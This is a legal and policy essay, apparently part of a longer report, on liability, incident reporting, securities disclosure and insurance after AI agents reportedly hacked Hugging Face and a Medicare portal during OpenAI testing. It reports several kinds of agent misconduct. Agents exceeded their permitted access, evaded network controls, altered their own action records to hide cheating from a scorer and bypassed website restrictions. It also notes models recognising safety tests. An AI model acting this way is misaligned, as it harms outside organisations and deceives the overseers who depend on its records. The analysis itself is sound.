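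California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company breached the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety. The state also alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These self-reported incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

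California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, that would be only $200,000 per defendant, though a court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests models, and these requests matter more.

A public nuisance claim is useful to a government worried about future harm, because the state doesn't have to show that it lost money. But a few hacked organisations aren't obviously a considerable number of people, so California will probably have to rely on the danger to everyone else. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

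OpenAI probably won't face any penalty in Australia. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the hack minor. Australia's laws against computer intrusion are also hard to apply when no person meant to break in.

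On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered, including one to consider a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit this offence if its model did something harmful and the company hadn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Prosecutors would have to prove something close to negligence instead of intent. A minor intrusion with little compensable loss has damaged OpenAI's reputation and may lead to criminal liability for the whole industry.

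### Was OpenAI careless?

In a negligence suit, Hugging Face would first have to overcome courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial loss. Most of its costs were presumably for investigating the attack and securing its systems, though it could argue that the agents had interfered with its property. In California, at least, Assembly Bill 316 would bar OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defence.

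Hugging Face would have good evidence that OpenAI had been warned. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through OpenAI's network. The staff on call decided not to stop the test. After an outage on 4 July, the security team rebuilt the affected service, and testing resumed. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board.

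Suppose stopping the tests for a week in June would have cost OpenAI $500,000, and a break-in would cost other people $10 million. Under the Learned Hand formula, OpenAI was negligent to continue if stopping would have lowered the chance of a break-in by more than 5 percentage points. The dispute would then be about what an experienced security team should have concluded from the alert.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but only "with the benefit of hindsight". It also says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the message board was. Their ignorance is a weak excuse in court, because the law generally treats what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge.

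OpenAI has a better argument on causation. The agents got around the rebuilt service within days, so a short pause might only have delayed them. Hugging Face would need to show that a better precaution, such as live monitoring or stronger isolation, would have worked. OpenAI has since adopted both. American courts generally don't accept later improvements as evidence of earlier carelessness, but they accept them as evidence that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

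The Medicare intrusion was harder to foresee. OpenAI had the warnings from May, but looking up medical spending is much less obviously dangerous than a hacking test. OpenAI didn't discover the June intrusion until August, so that intrusion doesn't prove what the company knew in July. A plaintiff could still use it to argue that the company's monitoring was poor.

Future defendants will find it harder to claim surprise, because Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat even unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence of poor safeguards. OpenAI's point that every laboratory has the same problem isn't a complete defence. Judge Learned Hand held in a 1932 case about tugboats without radios that a whole industry can be careless.

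### Is AI development abnormally dangerous?

A developer is not liable for negligence if it takes every reasonable precaution and its agent still breaks into somebody's systems. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework in that case. Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the developer would be liable even without negligence.

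The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, has a two-part test for whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, as blasting does, and it must not be in common use. Some courts use an older six-factor test, whose factors include whether the activity suits its location and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers.

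Frontier AI development probably satisfies the common-use part because only a few companies train the most advanced models, even though millions of people use chatbots. Similarly, many people benefit from tunnels, but few do the blasting needed to build them.

The risk part is much harder. A plaintiff who proves that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by acting on the June alert has also shown that reasonable care would have worked, which suggests that negligence law is enough. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in 1990 when it refused to apply strict liability to a chemical leak from a railway tank car, because it saw no reason to think that careful handling couldn't have prevented the leak. Hugging Face could claim both negligence and strict liability, but the evidence for one would weaken the other.

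The test also requires a risk of *physical* harm. Neither intrusion is known to have injured anyone or destroyed equipment. Even if a court accepted that an agent could cause physical harm by shutting down a hospital, strict liability would normally compensate only physical harm, not the cost of Hugging Face's investigation.

Much depends on how a court defines the activity. "AI development" includes a lot of harmless work. "Testing an agent's hacking ability with reduced safeguards" sounds more like blasting, and a court might accept that definition after a serious accident, but it would not cover the Medicare intrusion, which began with a research question.

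### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who wrote about responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, had proposed a broader solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The paper calls for strict liability for harm from the dangerous capabilities of advanced AI. It also calls for courts to add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer took an uninsurable risk, meaning a risk of harm too large for any developer or insurer to pay for.

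Ordinary compensation does little to discourage a company from risking more damage than it can pay for. A company with $100 billion in assets loses the same amount whether it causes $100 billion of damage or $10 trillion, and after the worst disasters there may be no survivors to bring a lawsuit. Weil would make the company pay for these risks in advance, through cases that courts can still decide.

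Suppose a weakness gives a test a 20% chance of leading to a break-in that costs its victim $5 million, an expected loss of $1 million. The same weakness also creates a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million. The developer will be sued over the weakness only if the break-in occurs, so punitive damages would have to be $100 million ÷ 0.2, or $500 million, for the developer to bear the full expected cost.

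If a $3 million precaution would halve both risks, it would prevent $50.5 million in expected harm. Without punitive damages, the precaution would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $500,000, so the developer would probably skip it. With punitive damages, it would reduce that liability by the full $50.5 million.

This reasoning fits the Hugging Face attack well, since OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". But the numbers would be very hard to establish in court. The punitive damages should be $5 million if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10 million, but $50 billion if it is 1 in 1,000. Experts' estimates of that chance differ by at least that much, and a jury would have no past catastrophes to check them against.

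American law also limits punitive damages. Most states require something worse than carelessness, such as malice or recklessness. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and the award in the example is 100 times the compensation. A cap of nine times would reduce the award to $45 million and the developer's expected liability to $10 million, about a tenth of the expected harm. The court has sometimes considered potential as well as actual harm, but in 2007 it ruled that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. A new statute could remove the state-law obstacles, but not the constitutional ones.

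Large awards might discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion, which the Australian government had not noticed, by reviewing old tests. A company facing $500 million for every small break-in might decide not to look, unless it paid much less for incidents it reported promptly. The proposal also can't work on a system that causes no small accidents before a large one.

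### The Senate's proposals

In September 2026, senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when its misuse causes harm. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A bill would still have to pass both chambers and would normally need the president's signature.

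An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let people bring product-liability claims against AI developers in federal court. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill would help the families suing over chatbots more clearly than it would help Hugging Face, because a court might not consider a model in an internal test a product.

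### Immunity and compensation funds

Some proposals would reduce the number of lawsuits. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability with two alternatives. Conditional immunity protects a developer from lawsuits in return for safety measures such as outside audits and published information about its models. A no-fault fund compensates victims without deciding who was to blame.

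Haykel's examples show why a fund might be useful. In 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had designed safeguards to prevent this. Proving that OpenAI was careless would cost far more than the journalist lost.

Immunity encourages companies to be open about their practices, since disclosure can't lead to a ruinous judgment. But it leaves the loss with the victim. If OpenAI had passed an audit in June and gained immunity, Hugging Face would have had to cover its own losses from the July attack. Immunity also relies on the audit to catch dangers, and an auditor who checked the written rules might have missed the message board. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 bill, limits this problem by covering only tools that professionals such as doctors use with their clients, so it wouldn't protect a developer whose agent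 hacked a stranger.

A fund would pay Hugging Face quickly, but it could weaken the incentive to be careful. If every developer contributes $10 million a year, one that spends $3 million on better isolation still owes the full $10 million. The fund could charge more to developers with poor safety records, or compensate the victim first and then recover the money from the developer if it was careless. The United States already compensates people for vaccine injuries from a fund financed by a tax on each dose.

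Neither approach does much to help people who are harmed indirectly. Even with a fund, the man who lost his benefits adviser would still have to show that the chatbot led to the layoffs.

I think a fund that can recover money from careless developers is the most promising of these for break-ins, since the cause is usually traceable and the victim may be too small to sue.

### What developers must report

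California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to public authorities. They differ on deadlines and on what counts as serious.

| Law | What it covers | Deadline | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or tampering with a model's weights; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Possibly | Probably not |
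| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar incidents | 72 hours | Too early | Too early |
| EU AI Act | Deaths, serious harm to health or property, major disruption of infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights | Without undue delay; a voluntary code allows five days for serious cyber breaches | Arguably | Doubtful |

Under SB 53, catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face attack fell far short of that threshold. SB 53 might still cover it, because the law also applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents altered records of their own actions to hide cheating from the scorer. The law exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, but this test was meant to measure hacking. The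 Medicare agent got around a website's restrictions, but no public evidence suggests that it deceived OpenAI.

The EU's rules apply to models on the European market, but the model mainly responsible for the July attack was for internal use only. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, played a smaller part. A regulator could reasonably expect OpenAI to report the attack, but OpenAI could dispute that it had to.

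Australia leaves disclosure to the companies for now. The government says it will make reporting mandatory, but the review's recommendation was only to "consider" time-bound reporting. It set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay in disclosing the Medicare intrusion. Of the 97 days, 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the intrusion, 29 more before it emailed Services Australia, and another 14 before the government told the public. A 15-day limit starting on 12 August, when OpenAI recorded the intrusion, would have brought the email forward by two weeks, while better monitoring could have brought it forward by nearly eight.

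These laws also require reports to regulators, not to the organisation whose systems an agent has entered. A funder of research on AI agents can fill that gap by requiring the developer, in the grant agreement, to contact any affected organisation's security team within 72 hours. It could also require the developer to monitor tests as they run and to name someone with the authority to stop them.

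## Anthropic's prospectus: disclosing liability to investors and insurers

Laws on reporting AI incidents apply after something has gone wrong, whereas securities law requires warnings earlier, when a company offers its shares to the public. Before first selling shares on an American stock exchange, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of this document is a prospectus for investors, which includes a section on "risk factors" that could make the shares lose value.

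Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) reports that risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which also develops AI. The shares began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that investors bought 980 million of them at $83 each, or $81.3 billion in total.

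### What Anthropic warned about

Some of the warnings concern the answers Anthropic's models give. The company told investors that, despite its safeguards, people had used its models in ways that could lead to self-harm or violence, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

Others concern deliberate misuse, for example to develop weapons or break into computers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's admission that people might get around its safeguards, or that the company might accidentally disable them. How thoroughly Anthropic checks customers' identities also depends on how they get access. Anthropic gave an example from September 2025, when it detected what it called a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool against about 30 targets, successfully in a few cases.

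Anthropic's agents can work inside a customer's systems for days with little supervision. They could delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse, and Anthropic warned that the liability caps in its contracts might not protect it if they did. It also said the law hasn't settled whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service, or when an agent can bind the organisation that uses it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" by themselves. He suggested that the developers or users who instruct them would be liable, although he wondered whether that would be fair to an innocent user.

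Anthropic also uses its models to help build their successors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warns a flaw could pass from one model to the next and be difficult to detect or fix. New models could also arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them and make them safe.

In a draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic acknowledged that a model may recognise a safety test, which limits what the company can learn from the result. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* adds that the draft called safety work "resource-intensive" but gave no figure for its cost. Anthropic had separately said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in one week of July. Investors would learn more about its precautions from a figure for the whole year than from further warnings.

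### Anthropic's own effect on the pace of AI

Anthropic partly treats its contribution to faster or riskier AI as a risk. It said in the September draft that its development of highly advanced models "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm", and in the public filing that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

Anthropic strengthened this warning on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company said in an amendment that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which would trigger extra safety rules. Companies often revise a filing at the request of SEC staff, but National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) cautions that some changes just reflect new developments in the business. Either reason could explain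 this amendment.

None of these warnings covers the third-order effect, in which Anthropic's progress leads other companies to build dangerous systems sooner. Anthropic discussed competitors mainly as a danger to itself, because they might take fewer precautions and an accident at any of them could turn the public and regulators against the whole industry.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, reads the filing as treating slow progress as a risk too. By his account, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself, and won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He also complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The passive voice matters because a warning about systems that might be "misused, replicated, weaponized" leaves out who would have built them.

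The share sale could speed up AI development. Anthropic expected to receive about $79.4 billion from it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That is more than 2,600 times Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. But Anthropic already had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it might have done much of this work without the new money.

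Anthropic may have had no legal duty to discuss its effect on other companies, because who starts a race makes little difference to the value of its shares. If Anthropic starts one and a competitor causes an accident, its shareholders lose money through the backlash, but Anthropic had already warned them of that risk.

### What investors can sue over

US securities law requires companies to disclose material facts, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The US Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company. An unlikely catastrophe can therefore be material if it would destroy the business.

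Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a company's registration statement was materially false. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the law required or that they needed to avoid being misled. Investors don't have to prove that the company was careless or dishonest. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated properly, but the company can't.

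Suppose Anthropic's shares are worth $60 when an investor sues over a misleading statement. She can recover up to $23 a share, the difference between $60 and the $83 offering price. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first day has the same $23 limit, because the law measures the loss from the offering price. If Anthropic proves that $15 of the $23 fall had other causes, each investor gets $8 a share. For all 980 million shares, that would be about $7.8 billion.

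If one of Anthropic's agents shut down a hospital and the share price fell, these investors might have an easier claim than the patients, who would have to prove negligence or a defective product. But the investors could win only if Anthropic had misled them. The 93 pages of warnings therefore protect Anthropic as well as inform investors, so their length isn't good evidence of unusual candour. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

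A company can also mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook warned in 2016 that somebody might misuse its users' data, when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica already had. In 2023, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over that warning. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but then dropped the case. Anthropic reduced this risk by mentioning actual misuse and cybersecurity incidents alongside hypothetical ones.

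Statements outside the filing can also lead to claims, though investors then usually have to prove that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. This promise would be hard to prove false because he didn't say what would make him confident. A promise to delay any model that failed a particular test would be much easier to check.

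### Chakravorti's public risk statement

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, thinks a test based on investors' interests is too narrow. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) accepts that Anthropic discussed catastrophes, job losses and rogue agents, but objects that it discussed them as possible costs to itself and didn't count the harm its products could do to everyone else. He found one passing mention of overreliance on AI and none of deskilling.

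A serious harm can be immaterial to investors. Suppose a company's AI costs outsiders $200 million and the company expects to pay 2% of that, or $4 million, in compensation. That $4 million would be about 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Investors could reasonably ignore it, even though outsiders would bear the other $196 million in losses.

Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to other people. On deskilling, for instance, it would report who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He compares the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled with the charity Oxfam. The register records who bore the harm from each risk and how ready the remedies are.

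He bases part of his argument on Anthropic's legal form. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests with those of people its conduct materially affects. Delaware law requires such companies to report on how they have served those people, but they need only send the report to shareholders. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty to balance, so an outsider who loses a job or an adviser has no claim under that law.

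Chakravorti's examples are weaker than his general point. They include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content, and a Polish doctor who lost skill. Anthropic's products didn't cause any of these harms, and the colonoscopy results behind the Polish example are still disputed. Anthropic did consider the wider economy. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company expected AI to cause economic disruption and committed $200 million to work with governments on studying it. Chakravorti says the company's other public-benefit disclosures describe efforts rather than results, and the same is true of this commitment.

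### Should investors' interests be the only test?

Financial materiality requires a company to disclose what matters to investors. Impact materiality requires it to disclose how its activities affect other people, even if those effects never cost the company anything. Double materiality requires both kinds of disclosure.

Supporters of financial materiality alone argue that serious harm eventually leads to fines, lawsuits or lost customers for the company, so a complete account of its financial risks will include the harm too. Courts can also judge what matters to an investor more easily than what matters to society. If companies were liable for every poor guess about their effects on society, their lawyers would probably make those guesses as vague as possible.

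Some evidence supports the worry about vagueness. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began warning about cyberattacks whether or not they were particularly exposed. Their warnings became less useful for predicting which companies would later suffer a breach.

On the other hand, disclosure can protect people who own no shares. When American mine operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, injuries at their mines fell. A safety record is also harder to turn into boilerplate than a warning, because it lists events that can be counted.

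The first argument for financial materiality holds only if the harm ends up costing the company money. Indirect harm often doesn't, since no court would make anyone compensate the man who lost his benefits adviser. A team from Germany, Britain and Italy has tested whether such harms appear in companies' filings anyway.

### Comparing 1,901 incidents with company filings

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026, and 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI in at least one incident. For 1,901 of the incidents, about a fifth, they had filings from both before and after the incident.

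The researchers sorted incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. A warning counted if it covered the incident's type of risk, even if the company hadn't predicted the particular event. For example, a warning about security vulnerabilities in a company's AI counted if somebody then exploited one.

Two of Anthropic's language models did most of the sorting. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled everything and gave a supporting quotation for each label on an incident. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently labelled a sample of the incidents and every warning in which Opus had found a risk. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. If they agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.8.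 Kappa between Opus and a person was 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages from filings.

| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies hadn't disclosed the type of risk involved before 1,049 of the incidents. They added the risk to their next regular filing or reported the incident itself in only 99 of these cases (9%). Companies reported fewer than 2% of all the incidents.

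Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, in which AI makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. But they covered the risk types of only 2% of social system harms, Allmendinger and colleagues' term for damage to the information people rely on, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors about that type of harm. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet hadn't disclosed that type of risk before the incident and didn't disclose it in its next filing.

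This is good evidence against relying on financial materiality to reveal harm to society, but the 50% figure is less solid than the contrast between 67% and 2%. The share that companies never disclosed fell to 42% when the team used seven broad categories instead of 24, and to 26% when a warning about any harm from AI counted. Stricter matching would raise the share, because nearly half of the valid matches relied on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

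Filings from earlier years may also understate how much companies now disclose about AI risk. Only 12% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, named AI as a material risk in 2023, but 72% did in 2025. The two coding models come from the same developer and could make the same mistakes, so the checks by people are more convincing than the agreement between the models.

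The incidents aren't a random sample of AI harm. The databases include only events that somebody noticed, and a developer that hadn't registered with the SEC had no filings to compare. Anthropic's prospectus came out too late for the study to include it.

A company that omits a warning hasn't necessarily broken the law, because the risk may have been immaterial to investors. A warning might not have prevented the harm either. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest either adopting double materiality or having public authorities hold companies to account for these harms. In the earlier example, a $2 billion fine would raise the company's cost from an immaterial $4 million to about 6% of nine months' revenue, and the company would have to warn investors about it.

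The European Union's sustainability reporting standards already require double materiality. They cover ten topics, including climate change and workers, but none is specifically about AI.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Anthropic told investors that any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole insurance industry, might not have enough "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic incident. It also said it might be unable to buy insurance for some AI risks on reasonable terms, or at all.

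Insurers are especially exposed when an AI model makes the same mistake for many customers at once. An insurer can plan for about ten unrelated $1 million fires a year among 1,000 businesses. But if all 1,000 use the same model and a mistake it makes causes each of them a $1 million loss, the insurer owes $1 billion.

According to EconoFact, insurers also lack reliable data on AI incidents, and some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims themselves. In October 2025, Semafor reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though sources disputed the figure. The reported maximum is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors in its copyright settlement.

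Ordinary businesses may also have less cover than they think. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest version for general liability policies removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for claims such as defamation.

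If a shop's chatbot overstates how much weight a ladder can hold and the ladder collapses, the broad exclusion could leave the shop to pay for any injury. Because insurers choose whether to add these exclusions, another shop with the same chatbot might still be covered.

General liability policies don't usually cover purely financial loss, so anyone who gives benefits advice needs professional liability insurance to cover bad advice, whether or not AI is involved. Professional liability policies can also have AI exclusions. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* advises policyholders to check all their policies, including cyber insurance and the policies that protect directors, for new exclusions.

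Specialist policies can fill some of the gaps. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for AI that performs worse than expected. Such a policy might pay if a chatbot's error rate rose from 2% to 8%, but not for errors within the expected 2%. A buyer therefore needs to know which baseline the insurer will use, and whether a change to the underlying model affects the cover.

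Applicants should expect an insurer to ask which models they use, what decisions depend on them, who checks the results and what has gone wrong before. The insurer may also want test results, and contracts in which the applicant has promised to pay for other people's losses. In Britain, a business must disclose every circumstance it knows, or ought to know, that would influence a prudent insurer's decision. American insurers rely more on the questions in their application forms, but a business can still lose its cover if it gives a materially false answer.

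A business can lose its insurance if it misdescribes its safeguards to the insurer. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued an electronics manufacturer that had said it used multi-factor authentication (a second check when someone logs in). After a ransomware attack, Travelers discovered that the manufacturer used it only to protect the firewall, and the two companies agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. A business that tells its insurer that "a person reviews every AI answer" could lose its insurance in the same way if staff review only one answer in 20.

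As with AI, insurers first excluded cyber risk from ordinary policies and then sold specialist cover for it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, estimates that this took roughly 20 years. It argues that cyber insurers never developed good ways to verify what their customers told them, so they could charge for risk but did little to reduce it. For AI, it proposes a national incident database modelled on the confidential reporting system for American aviation. The database would give insurers some of the data they lack, but only if companies reported far more incidents than they disclose to investors.

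### A disclosure for a small grant applicant

A small non-profit has no shareholders to warn, but it can apply a similar test. It should disclose any fact that could change whether the funder pays, the insurer provides cover or a user relies on an answer.

Suppose a non-profit with four employees asks a foundation for $120,000 to offer the housing-benefit chatbot at a second agency. Its draft application contains this warning:

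> Our chatbot uses generative AI and may occasionally produce inaccurate information. We take safety seriously and encourage users to verify important answers.

Like the vaguest NeurIPS impact statements, this would fit almost any project. A useful version might read:

> The chatbot sometimes tells claimants that they don't need to report temporary work when they do. Someone who believes it may have to repay about $900 in benefits. In September, two former benefits advisers checked 500 randomly chosen answers from the first agency. Six of the 60 about temporary work were wrong, or 10%, though the true rate could be from 5% to 20%. We expect 3,000 of these questions a year, so at 10% about 300 answers would be wrong. We don't know how many people would act on them, but if one in ten did, 30 people would owe a total of $27,000. We will therefore send people with these questions to the agency's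 advice line until the chatbot answers 150 test questions on temporary work without a mistake. Four of the other 440 answers were also wrong. At that rate, we expect about 200 wrong answers a year on other subjects, and we haven't yet estimated what they would cost. An adviser will check 200 answers a month, and we will switch the chatbot off if six or more are wrong. Helen Brandt, our service manager, is responsible for these checks and can switch the chatbot off without anyone's approval. People who never use the chatbot could also be harmed, because the agency may cut the advice line's hours if fewer people call. It has promised not to do so for a year and will send us waiting times every month. We use an existing commercial model and won't publish model weights or training data, so we don't expect to speed up the development of more dangerous AI. Our general liability policy excludes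 generative AI, and our professional liability insurer hasn't confirmed that it covers the chatbot, so we are treating losses from the chatbot as uninsured. We have $60,000 in reserves.

A run of 150 correct answers makes an error rate above about 2% unlikely, while a run of 20 is compatible with a rate as high as 14%. In a monthly check of 200 answers, an error rate of about 1% should produce about two wrong answers, and six or more only about once in eight years. If the rate rose to 4%, a threshold of six wrong answers would have about an 80% chance of catching the change in the first month.

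The foundation can now attach conditions to the grant. It might withhold the launch payment until the professional liability insurer confirms in writing that it covers the chatbot, or until the non-profit has estimated the cost of the other 200 mistakes. It could also ask what will happen to the advice line after the first year, since the agency's promise expires then and the savings may become tempting.

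The specific version may make the non-profit look less safe than a competitor that admits nothing, so the foundation should ask every applicant for the same information. A claimant's lawyer could also use the 10% figure against the non-profit, as with any written error rate.

The non-profit has to update the disclosure when the facts change, for example after a new model or benefit rule. It should also give the insurer the same test results it gives the foundation. If it reports the 10% error rate in its grant application but tells the insurer that it knows of no problems, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy when the first claimant claims her $900.
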